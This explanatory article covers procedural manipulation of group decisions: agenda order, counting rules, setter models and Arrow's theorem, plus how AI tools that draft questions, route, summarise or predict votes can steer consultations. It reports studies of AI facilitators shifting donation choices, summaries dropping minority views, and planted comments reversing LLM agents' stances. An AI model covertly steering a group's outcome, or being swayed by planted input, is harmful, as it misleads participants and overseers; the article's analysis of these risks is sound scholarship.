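# Procedural manipulation when AI systems design or run collective decisions

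## What does it mean to steer a group decision through procedure?

Procedural manipulation means choosing or running a decision procedure to produce a particular result, without persuading or bribing anyone or miscounting votes. This is possible because every group needs some way of turning many opinions into one decision, and different ways often give different decisions. Political scientists and economists have studied it mainly in committees, parliaments and elections. Researchers and some public bodies now use AI systems to draft questions, choose which opinions participants see, sort opinions into camps, write summaries, and count or predict preferences.

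In his *Letters*, Pliny the Younger describes an early case, a Roman senate debate that Whitton, in *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, dates to AD 105. The consul Afranius Dexter had died, perhaps by suicide and perhaps killed by his household, and the senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen. Pliny proposed acquittal, another senator proposed banishment, and a third proposed death. The supporters of banishment and death sat together. They wanted the senate to vote first on whether to condemn the freedmen at all, and then on the penalty. Pliny's camp was larger than either of the others, though apparently smaller than the two combined. He moved that the senate count all three opinions separately, and the motion carried.

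Pliny gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose 40 senators want acquittal, 35 want banishment and 25 want death, and those who want acquittal or death all rank banishment second. In the two-step vote, condemnation wins by 60 to 40, and banishment then beats death by 75 to 25. In the three-way count, acquittal wins with 40 votes. The result changes from banishment to acquittal even though no senator has changed his mind about the freedmen.

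The letter also records that the senator who had proposed death saw what a three-way count would do, so he dropped his motion and backed banishment, and his followers went with him. That left acquittal and banishment, and Pliny does not say which won. Whitton reads the outcome as acquittal, but on the invented figures banishment would have won by 60 to 40.

### What the definition leaves out

Procedural manipulation differs from persuasion, which changes what people think of the options. Pliny did a good deal of persuading that day, but about how to count the votes, not whether the freedmen were guilty. It also differs from fraud, which breaks the procedure, as when an official misreports a tally, because a procedural manipulator can follow every rule. Nor is it the same as tactical voting. The senator who abandoned the death penalty cast his own vote tactically, under a rule that his opponent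 Pliny had changed for everyone.

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of structuring a situation so that one wins. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, treats it as a form of situational manipulation, which alters people's circumstances instead of working directly on their state of mind. Some situational manipulation changes people's decisions, as when a wrecking amendment makes a bill so unattractive that its own supporters vote it down. Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, can change the result without changing any votes. Noggle puts all of Riker's examples in this second category, and procedural manipulation in its purest form belongs there too.

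A result can also depend on procedure when nobody has manipulated it. Procedural sensitivity is how much a result would have differed under another reasonable procedure, whatever anyone intended. A club that has used the same voting rule for fifty years may face a close three-way choice and get a winner that another rule would have rejected. A procedure may even favour one side year after year by accident. It becomes manipulation when somebody chooses or keeps it to get a particular result.

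### Cycles and the order of votes

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, the agenda is the set of options put to a group, together with the order and grouping in which the group decides them. The agenda setter is the person or system that controls the agenda. The aggregation rule turns individual votes, rankings or ratings into a group result. Pliny's motion changed both the agenda and the aggregation rule. It regrouped the options and replaced a series of majority votes with a single count in which the option with the most votes wins.

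A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the invented figures, banishment is a Condorcet winner because it beats acquittal by 60 to 40 and death by 75 to 25. It would have lost the three-way count.

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by a majority, a pattern theorists call a majority cycle.

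If a group votes on two options at a time and discards the loser, the result depends on the order of the votes and on whether members look ahead. In sincere voting, members choose the option they prefer at each step, while in strategic voting they also consider what later votes will produce.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
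| A against B | Survivor against C | C | B |
| B against C | Survivor against A | A | C |
| C against A | Survivor against B | B | A |

When members vote sincerely, the option that enters last always wins. But in the first row, the voter who ranks A first can foresee that A would then lose to C, her last choice. She votes for B instead, so B survives and then beats C. Looking ahead changes the winner in every row. The agenda setter can still make any option win by choosing the right order, provided the setter knows the members' rankings and whether they vote sincerely or look ahead. There are theorems on how far this power extends with more voters and more options.

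### Where an AI system can act

A large online consultation has many more points of control than a committee, where the chair controls a few votes. No participant can read everything, so software has to select which contributions get attention. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, compares the algorithms that do this to the rules of order in a parliament. People have also proposed using AI well beyond online platforms. According to *Agora* (2026), the researcher McKinney has identified eleven possible uses across the life of a citizens' assembly, from helping to set the agenda to writing consensus statements.

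| Stage | What an AI system may do | Power at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Remit and question | Draft the question and its scope | Excludes some answers before anyone speaks |
| Options | Write or shortlist proposals | Nobody can choose what is missing from the list |
| Recruitment | Select and balance participants | Changes whose preferences count |
| Routing | Decide which statement or argument a participant sees next | Gives some ideas a wide hearing and others almost none |
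| Clustering | Sort people or opinions into camps | Fixes how many sides there appear to be, and how large each is |
| Summarising | Condense the contributions | Removes views from the record that later steps rely on |
| Aggregation | Apply the counting rule, or predict votes that nobody cast | Picks a winner from a given set of preferences |
| Reporting | Write up the result | Shapes what the deciding body believes the group wanted |

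The early stages of a decision are the easiest to overlook. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI authority often begins before any decision, when a system helps define what the decision is about. The wording of an assembly's remit can already narrow its conclusions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical assembly of 100 UK citizens who spend 60 hours on the question "How should the UK address the risks of AI persuasion?" Members could propose many remedies, but the wording makes it awkward for them to conclude that the risks are small, or that some other risk deserves the 60 hours. Organisers would choose the members by lot and balance them by geography, age, gender, education and home ownership, but not by their existing views on AI. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests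 AI tools through which citizens would help set an assembly's agenda or identify the key issues in a bill. Involving the public in this way would not remove the problem, because the tools would still have to condense what citizens sent in.

In the middle stages, the power to steer the decision comes from gaps in the data. Grossi describes a table with a row for each participant, a column for each idea, and most cells empty. Routing, the choice of which ideas each participant sees, determines which cells are filled. For this reason, Polis, a platform where people agree or disagree with one another's short statements, shows different statements to different people. Any map of opinion drawn afterwards relies on estimates for the cells left empty.

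In the later stages of a decision, it becomes harder to separate helping with the decision from making it. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed projects that used language models to summarise, aggregate opinion, represent individuals or facilitate discussion. They observe that summarising is, at the limit, itself a decision procedure, because it turns many inputs into one output. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, joins several stages. One model writes candidate statements (draft group positions), another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner from those predictions.

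### Who might be steering

The developer of the software or model sets defaults that carry over into every consultation that uses it. The convener, which commissions and configures a particular consultation, has less reach but a clearer stake in the outcome. It usually words the question, and on many platforms it can add seed statements before the first participant arrives.

A model can also bias a process through tendencies it picked up in training, even when nobody intends it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue for AI-assisted deliberation in *Position*, acknowledge that summaries by language models often under-represent minority viewpoints. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in live discussion in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In groups of three, 879 participants discussed for five minutes how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200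 among charities, and then each person chose a final split. In one of the two studies, the AI facilitators were given little beyond the goal of helping the group agree. Across the experiments, facilitators moved the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points but did not significantly improve overall agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators shifted the money.

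The 5.5-point figure warrants caution because it is the largest of the shifts the researchers found in an exploratory analysis. The shifts also came from choices people made themselves after a conversation, so some of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. A summary that drops minority views is a clearer case of steering through procedure, because it doesn't change any participant's opinion.

An outsider can also steer a decision without breaking into any system. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted ten comments about a political recall into the material that AI agents read. The agents ran on three models from 2025, all of which initially leaned against the recall. Ten comments in favour moved their average stance from -0.18 to -0.01, where zero is neutral. The agent running on Claude moved from -0.11 to +0.16, which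 reversed its verdict. Ten comments against had a much weaker effect. Choosing more extreme comments roughly doubled the shift. The experiment tested single agents rather than group decisions, but an agent that reads public submissions for a consultation takes in text from strangers in the same way.

### Three tests and a biased tool

Suppose a council has a model summarise ten thousand submissions on a planning question. The model tends to leave out minority views, and neither the council nor its developer knows this. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for manipulation, and the tests give different answers about whether anyone manipulated this decision.

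On a strict test of intent, a procedure that steers a group decision is not manipulative if nobody aimed at the result. That matches ordinary usage but is harder to defend when software does the steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones produce more votes for a certain candidate. If a person had picked the same variations, we would call it manipulation. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, or say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is Klenk's, in *(Online) Manipulation*, which defines manipulation as careless influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers a legal counterpart, in which a court could impute intent to an AI system from its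 designer, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects, much as in negligence.

Under the carelessness standard, whether the council manipulated the decision depends on what it could have known. Researchers have already documented the tendency to drop minority views, so a council that never checks for it has a weak excuse. If the council finds the bias, sees that it helps its preferred plan and leaves the tool running, the bias is no longer an accident but manipulation, even though the software is the same. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists a system's incentive to alter people's behaviour or beliefs as a separate axis beside intent, covertness and harm. This axis helps in assessing the interface algorithm, which gains from every extra vote, but is of little use for the summariser, which gains nothing from either side's victory.

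Concealment is the most popular test for manipulation in writing on digital technology, where several scholars define manipulation as hidden influence. The summariser's influence is hidden from both the council and the public, but it would not meet a test that required a hidden intention, because it has none. Noggle's objection to the concealment test seems decisive for procedures, since gerrymandering is still gerrymandering when a party does it openly. Pliny argued for his three-way count on the floor of the senate. Enríquez and colleagues likewise observe that a system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. If the council printed a notice admitting that its summaries under-report minorities, the summaries would still be biased. Openness also helps less when procedures are complicated. The political theorist Andrew Sabl, whose argument Noggle relays,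 thinks that politicians can overwhelm outsiders with so much procedural detail that few can see what is going on.

The remaining test is whether informed participants would reject the procedure. It adapts an idea from James Fishkin, the inventor of deliberative polling, who holds that a message manipulates a person if it is meant to change her views in a way she would not accept on reflection under good conditions. This version drops the requirement of intention and applies to procedures instead of messages. By this test the summariser is manipulative, since few people would submit an opinion to a process they knew was likely to lose it. Because the test depends on what informed participants would accept, satisfaction surveys are poor evidence. The participants in the charity experiment liked having a facilitator, but they did not know about the 5.5 points.

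A weakness of this test is that people who know which side a procedure helps will tend to judge it by that, so the losers of any close vote could reject a decent rule. The test therefore has to be whether they would accept the procedure before knowing how their own side would fare under it, and the answer will often be a guess. Although intent separates manipulation from accident, this test is still the most useful of the three for deciding whether a tool needs fixing, because that decision should not have to wait for proof of anyone's motives.

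### The objection that no procedure is neutral

Riker saw little to condemn in the chair of an aviation club who arranged the members' votes on which aircraft to lease so that his own favourite would win. As Noggle reports the argument, different procedures would have given different results, so the club had no single collective preference for the chair to override. He could not have set an outcome-neutral agenda, and it would be odd to demand that he pick one that worked against him. Any developer or convener could make the same defence, since they too have to put some statement first and use some rule to count the votes.

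The argument is strongest where there is a majority cycle and weaker in a case like the Roman one. On the invented figures, banishment would beat either rival head to head but would have lost under Pliny's count. This does not settle the matter, because not everyone accepts that such an option, called a Condorcet winner, ought to win. Noggle's own reply is that the lack of a uniquely correct map of electoral districts does not make all maps equally legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man still may not shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

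Procedures that aren't neutral can still differ in who chose them, when, and how much that person knew about the votes. The aviation chair could have drawn lots for the order, let the members decide it, or fixed it before anyone had named an aircraft. If the members' preferences formed a cycle, the winner would still have been arbitrary, but the chair would not have chosen it. Pliny made his motion when the senators were already sitting in their camps and he could see how many were in each. Software that predicts rankings, as the Habermas Machine does from participants' written opinions, could give a convener similar information before anyone votes. To choose the counting rule without that information, the convener would have to commit to it before the opinions came in, not just before the vote.

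## How far can control of the agenda determine the outcome?

Parliaments mostly use one of two procedures to choose from a list of options. Under the amendment procedure, members vote between the first two options, then between the winner and the third, and so on down the list. Under the successive procedure, members vote on one option at a time and stop when a majority accepts one. If they reject all but the last, the last option wins by default. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and the United States among the users of the amendment procedure. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and at least ten other European countries use the successive procedure.

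In the earlier majority cycle, three voters rank the options A B C, B C A and C A B. If they vote sincerely under the amendment procedure, the option introduced last always wins. Only one of the other two options can beat it, and that one has already lost the first vote.

The successive procedure gives different results with the same three voters. A sincere voter accepts an option only if she prefers it to every option still to come. If the order is A, B, C, only one voter accepts A, so A is rejected, and B then beats C. If the voters look ahead, they know that rejecting A leads to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, so A passes at the first vote.

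| Order A, B, C | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | C | B |
| Successive procedure | B | A |

Nobody's ranking differs between the cells of this table, and neither does the order of the options, yet each of the three wins somewhere.

### A majority favourite can still lose

When majority preferences form a cycle, one might argue that no option had a special claim to win. A Condorcet winner, which beats every other option head to head, should be safer from agenda control. Suppose two voters rank the options A B C, two rank them C B A, and one ranks them B A C. B is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and C by 3 to 2.

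A chair who wants A can get it under the successive procedure by putting B to the vote first. Only one voter ranks B first, so sincere voters reject it by 4 to 1, and A then beats C by 3 to 2. The two voters who rank C first voted against B, a compromise, and so helped A win, though A is their least favourite option. If the chair puts B second or last, B wins. C cannot win in any order because it loses to both A and B.

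The amendment procedure would have elected B from any position, since B wins every vote it takes part in. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) shows the same contrast with only three voters and four options. Bredereck and colleagues point out that on longer lists, sincere voting under the successive procedure guarantees victory to a Condorcet winner only if it is in one of the last two positions.

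In the five-voter example, B passes if voters are strategic. The supporters of C can see that rejecting B leads to A, so they accept B, and it passes by 3 to 2. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) proves more generally that if all voters look ahead, the order can change the outcome under both procedures, but only when there is no Condorcet winner. The paper also notes that the meaning of sincere voting is not obvious under the successive procedure. A voter who has to accept or reject B might ask whether B is good enough, instead of whether it is the best option left, and then B might pass even without strategic voting. So the example depends on an assumption about how people understand a yes-or-no vote.

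It is also unclear how often a chair gets such an opportunity. Bredereck and colleagues searched real voting data for orders that would make a chosen option win if everyone voted sincerely, and found that such orders rarely existed. They also cite research finding that successful strategic voting was very rare in the Norwegian parliament, which votes successively. Members there may seldom need it or seldom think of it. But Bredereck and colleagues' search covered only reorderings of a fixed list of options, and choosing what goes on the list often gives a chair more power.

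### One proposal, take it or leave it

The simplest way to stop a Condorcet winner from being chosen is to keep it off the agenda. Suppose a town must choose a level of spending from 0 to 10, each voter prefers levels closer to their own ideal, and the median voter's ideal is 5. Everyone whose ideal is 5 or lower prefers 5 to any higher level, and everyone whose ideal is 5 or higher prefers it to any lower level. Each group is a majority because it includes the median voter and everyone on one side. So 5 beats every other level in a head-to-head vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

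This is the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948. It requires only that preferences be single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes an option less the farther it lies from her ideal in a given direction. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) explains that single-peaked preferences on a line also rule out majority cycles. Under an open amendment rule, which lets any member propose an alternative, somebody always has a reason to propose 5, which no other option can beat.

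*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes votes in which only one person or body may make a proposal and the voters must either accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose a town's status quo spending is 2, the proposer's ideal is 9, and the median voter's ideal is 5. The median voter will accept anything between 2 and 8, because it is closer to 5 than the status quo is. A proposal of 7.9 gets her vote and the votes of everyone with a higher ideal, so it passes, even though a majority would rather spend 5. Looking ahead does not help the voters, because there is only one vote.

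| Status quo | Highest result the setter can get, up to 9 | Change from the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | just under 9 | almost 8 |
| 2 | just under 8 | almost 6 |
| 3 | just under 7 | almost 4 |
| 4 | just under 6 | almost 2 |
| 5 | 5 | none |
| 7 | 7 | none |

The setter's power comes from how much the median voter dislikes the status quo, and it shrinks as the status quo approaches her ideal. In the last row, by contrast, spending is at 7 and a majority would like to cut it to 5, but only the setter can propose the cut and does not want to. In their work on how agendas form, Barberà and Gerber likewise found that a chair may be able to keep certain issues from reaching the floor.

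Romer and Rosenthal drew the odd conclusion from their model that voters can be better off when officials may spend some money without asking them. On this scale, a town that lets its officials spend 4 without a vote ends up with just under 6. If voters must approve all spending, the status quo is 0 and officials can get 9. The officials need not be cynical. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

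A later policy change in Oregon came close to testing the model. Until 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, as the model predicts. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The original version assumes one setter, one vote, full turnout and no uncertainty about what voters want.

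### Two dimensions and the chaos theorem

Many decisions involve more than one question at once, and the median voter then provides little protection. Suppose three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cat, are choosing a site for a shared well. Ben lives 400 metres east of Ann, and Cat lives 400 metres north of Ann. Each wants the well as close to home as possible. The current plan is to put it 100 metres east and 100 metres north of Ann's house. A chair proposes four other sites, one at a time, and the neighbours vote sincerely between each new site and the current winner.

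| Site, starting from Ann's house | Ann's walk (m) | Ben's walk (m) | Cat's walk (m) | Votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m east, 100 m north (current plan) | 141 | 316 | 316 | |
| 290 m east, 290 m north | 410 | 310 | 310 | Ben, Cat |
| 290 m east, 280 m south | 403 | 301 | 739 | Ann, Ben |
| 670 m east, 100 m north | 677 | 288 | 734 | Ben, Cat |
| 660 m west, 100 m north | 668 | 1,065 | 725 | Ann, Cat |

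Every move wins by 2 to 1, and all three neighbours end up walking more than twice as far as under the original plan.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that an agenda setter can almost always reach any result if the setter knows the voters' preferences, can propose anything in any order, and faces sincere voters. The proof assumes that the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it, and that a majority decides each pairwise vote. Under these assumptions, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other unless some point is unbeaten. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) dropped the assumption about distance and required only that preferences be continuous and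 that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

The village shows why the theorem holds. Draw a straight line through Ben's and Cat's houses. Moving the well to its mirror image across that line would leave both of them as far from it as before. A site just short of the mirror image is slightly better for both, and they outvote Ann. The same method works for any two houses. Wherever the well is, at least one of the three mirror images lies farther from the middle of the village, so the chair can keep moving the well outwards. Once it is far enough out, a majority will vote to bring it back to any site sufficiently closer in, including the one the chair wanted from the start.

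With more voters, the mirrors are median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. When the number of voters is odd, an unbeaten point exists only if all the median lines cross at one spot. Charles Plott described the required arrangement in 1967. Roughly, one voter's ideal point must be exactly at the centre, with the others paired on opposite sides of it. A tiny change in one person's views can destroy this arrangement.

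McKelvey's chains also depend on jumps. The last move in the table shifts the well 1,330 metres, from one side of the village to the other. Norman Schofield's 1978 extension concerned paths that move gradually. As Miller explains, a majority stops supporting such a path when it reaches that majority's own median line. In two dimensions, this keeps the path more or less among the points that cannot be changed without making somebody worse off. This limit does not hold as the number of issues grows. In *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, Schofield (1983) proved that for almost all smooth preferences, every policy can be beaten once there are two dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or three if it is even. With one more dimension, cycles appear in every part of the space.

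### What the theorem does not claim about real voters

McKelvey proved that a path exists, but he did not show that committees drift along such paths by themselves, or that real chairs know enough to find them. Some readers still took these results to mean that anything can happen under majority rule, and Fiorina and Shepsle, in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, complained of the "mischief" the results had caused.

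Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, described the conditions an agenda setter needs to be all-powerful. The setter has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to act on very small differences. In the village, nobody gains more than 13 metres from any move they vote for, so neighbours who would not bother to move a well for less than 15 metres would have rejected all four moves. The voters must also fail to plan ahead, or be unable to because they learn of each proposal only when it comes up. Finally, the original plan must not return, because a last vote between it and the site to the west would restore it by 3 to 0. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last, so whatever replaces it must beat it directly.

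Feld and colleagues also used the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, to work out how far each vote can move the result. A small yolk means that the voters come close to having an unbeaten point at the centre. A single vote can increase the result's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. The village's yolk has a radius of about 117 metres, so each vote can add at most about 234 metres to that distance. That is a lot for such a small village, which is why four votes could do so much damage.

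With many voters, the yolk is expected to be small compared with the spread of opinion. Reaching an extreme result would then take a very long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the space. If a rule also requires each proposal to stay near the current one, outward movement almost stops. In one numerical example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and each proposal must be within 6 of the current one. If the current proposal is 30 from the centre, the setter can move it at most 0.2 farther out with the next vote.

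Moving the outcome towards the centre is much easier. From any status quo, an agenda of at most two votes can reach any point closer to the yolk's centre, even with strategic voters. A setter with moderate aims therefore doesn't need the long agendas McKelvey used to reach distant outcomes. The more realistic worry is that a setter will choose the winner from among many respectable compromises without anyone finding the result strange.

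Groups can also avoid cycles by splitting the question. Suppose the neighbours first decide how far east the well should go and then how far north. Ann's position is the median on both questions, so the well goes at her door. If they instead decide first how far to go north-east and then how far to go south-east, the well goes halfway between Ben's house and Cat's. Miller notes that voting one dimension at a time always produces a result that is stable on each dimension, but that rotating the dimensions changes the result. Whoever decides how to divide the question therefore has power over the outcome.

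### When voters look ahead

Strategic voters can limit a setter who has to announce the whole agenda in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters, four options and a setter who has no vote.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
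| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |

All three voters prefer Z to W, the setter's favourite. One option covers another if it beats that option head to head and also beats everything that option beats. W beats only X, while Z beats both W and X, so Z covers W. Nothing covers X, Y or Z, so these three make up the uncovered set. Nicholas Miller showed in 1980 that when people vote strategically under the amendment procedure, the winner is always in the uncovered set. So W cannot win under any order of the four options. The setter can still get X, her second choice, for instance with the order X, W, Z, Y.

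In 1985, Jeffrey Banks identified exactly which options an amendment agenda can produce when voters are strategic. These options, now called the Banks set, can be found by building chains in which each option beats all those below it. If no option outside a chain beats every option in it, the option at the top is in the Banks set. For example, among four options W, X, Y and Z, X is in the set if it beats Y and neither W nor Z beats both X and Y. The Banks set always lies within the uncovered set.

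These limits hold only if all the options are on the list. If the setter can remove Z, the remaining three form a cycle, and W can then win under an amendment agenda. Removing an option that would not have won may change which of the others can win.

The successive procedure protects the voters even less. With strategic voting, any option in the top cycle, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it, can win under some order. All four options here belong to it. The setter puts W first, followed by X, Y and Z. The voters know that rejecting W will lead to X, and Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so W passes even though every voter prefers Z.

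Barberà and Gerber proved that any result an order can produce under the amendment procedure can also be produced under the successive procedure, whatever size of majority the group requires. They also found that a simple majority makes the order irrelevant in more cases than any higher threshold does. In the remaining cases, no threshold is always the best defence against manipulation.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when the options are points in a space, a setter with a fixed agenda cannot get any result that the status quo covers. Feld and colleagues calculated that any result the setter can get lies at most four yolk radii farther from the centre than the status quo does. The chair's site west of the village is well beyond that limit. Shepsle and Weingast thought the constraint was loose and that the setter could often come close to her ideal, but their examples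 had only three voters. Feld and colleagues argue that the constraint tightens as the yolk shrinks.

### A setter who responds to each vote

Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, rather than fixing the agenda in advance. An AI system that drafted a new proposal after every round could do the same. In the four-option example, suppose Z is the status quo and there are three rounds. The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass, even though the voters foresee what will follow.

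To see why, start from the last round. The setter will propose her favourite among the options that can beat the status quo, which is Y if the status quo is Z, X if it is Y, and W if it is X. Suppose there are two rounds left and Z is still in force. If Y passes, the last round will produce X, and if Y fails, it will produce Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X, so Y passes and the group ends up with X. By the same reasoning, two rounds starting from Y end in W. The first vote, nominally between Y and Z, is therefore a choice between W and X, and Voters 1 and 3 prefer W.

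All three voters would be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept Z, but they cannot rely on one another to do so. If Z survived until the last round, the setter would propose Y, and Voters 2 and 3 would accept it.

Whether the setter can always get her favourite option depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which requires that for every other option, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. If this holds and there are enough rounds, she gets her favourite from any starting point. With a finite list, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough. If the condition fails, some starting points prevent her from getting it.

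The condition fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner other than the setter's favourite, as in the town choosing a spending level from 0 to 10. Once spending there has reached almost 8, no majority wants it any higher, however many rounds remain. In the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions, by contrast, the condition almost always holds. A setter with only one or two issues to decide may therefore gain by bundling them with others, even settled ones. If the package can include payments between members, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

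The freedom to respond can leave the setter worse off. Ali and colleagues change some of the majority preferences in their example so that the condition fails. A setter who could commit to proposing W and then Y would get W, because the voters would accept it to avoid Y. If she cannot commit, the voters know she would propose X in the second round, so they reject W and she has to settle for X.

Their voters also reason flawlessly through every later round and know what everyone else wants. That is a lot to expect of a real committee, and experiments can show how close people come to it. But the theorem gives reason to doubt that more sophisticated voters would be enough to constrain a setter. In the four-option example, strategic voters and voters who take each proposal at face value both end up with W against the flexible setter.

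The agenda setter needs a deadline. In earlier models where the group could reconsider forever, her power was severely limited because no vote was ever final. A single round may also be too few. She does best with a moderate number of rounds and a fixed end, and Ali and colleagues observe that she has a reason to invent a deadline where no natural one exists.

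## How far can the choice of counting rule determine the outcome?

Nine members of a housing co-operative rank three plans for an empty plot. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A. They all vote sincerely and at the same time, so neither tactics nor the order of votes can affect the result. The winner still depends on which counting rule the secretary uses.

Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its votes to that voter's next remaining choice, and repeats until one option is left. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Head-to-head comparison tests whether there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote.

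| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 4 | out | 5 | C |
| Borda (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Head-to-head (rivals beaten) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

More members rank Plan A first than any other plan, but five of the nine rank it last. Nobody ranks Plan B last, but only two rank it first. Plan C beats Plan A in the final round, though six members prefer Plan B to Plan C.

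Under approval voting, members tick every plan they can accept, and the same rankings could elect any of the three plans. If everyone ticks only their first choice, A wins with 4 votes. If everyone ticks their top two, B wins with 9. If only the two members who rank B first tick a second plan, C wins with 5.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must produce a group ranking from any possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher. The group's order between two options must depend only on how members rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No member may be a dictator, someone whose preferences always become the group's.

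The proof works by repeatedly shrinking a decisive set of members. A set is decisive if the group ranking follows its members whenever they all agree. The whole membership is decisive, because the rule respects unanimity. Any decisive set of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them C, A, B, and everyone outside the set ranks them B, C, A. The whole decisive set prefers A to B, so the group must rank A above B. Wherever C goes, either A is above C or C is above B. Only the first part prefers A to C, and only the second prefers C to B, so one part has prevailed over everybody else on a pair of options. By independence, it would have done so whatever anyone thought of the remaining option. A further step shows that a set with this power over one pair has it over every pair, so the part that prevailed is itself decisive.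 It can be split in the same way, and so on until the decisive set is a single person, who is a dictator.

Each of the co-operative's rules avoids a dictator but gives up another condition. Plurality, instant runoff and Borda all violate independence. Plurality would elect B instead of A if C dropped out, and instant runoff would elect B instead of C if A dropped out. Borda ranks A and C level, but without B, C would beat A by 5 to 4. Head-to-head comparison respects independence, but the majorities form a cycle, so it gives no ranking.

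Every rule has some drawback, so people can reasonably disagree about which drawback matters least. Several rules are defensible, but one that elected the option with the fewest first choices would be hard to justify on any grounds. Arrow's theorem does not show how often a rule will fail, and Arrow himself thought that most would work well much of the time. The theorem does not apply to rules based on ratings, but those rules depend on one voter's 7 out of 10 meaning roughly the same as another's.

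### Choosing the rule after seeing the votes

Suppose the secretary favours A and has to choose a rule before the ballots come in. Plurality might help A, but if A's opponents unite behind B, B will win. If she can choose the rule after reading the ballots, she can make any of the three plans win and still have a respectable argument for the rule she chose.

The secretary's choice of rule also undermines neutrality, a protection that each rule offers on its own. A neutral rule treats the options alike, so swapping two options on every ballot swaps them in the result. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to online deliberation. Plurality, instant runoff and Borda all pass it. But a secretary who looks at the ballots and uses whichever of these rules elects A is in effect following a different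 rule, under which A wins if any of the three would elect it. That rule is not neutral because it favors A, even though she can truthfully say she counted the votes by a neutral method.

She may not need to see the ballots if she has a good forecast, and how accurate it must be depends on which outcome she wants. To make A win under plurality, she needs to know only that A has the largest bloc and that the five voters opposed to A will split three to two between B and C, in either direction. To make C win under instant runoff, she needs a more precise forecast, because if one of C's three supporters ranked B first instead, C would be eliminated first and B would win. The Habermas Machine's predicted rankings could serve as such a forecast.

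### Clones

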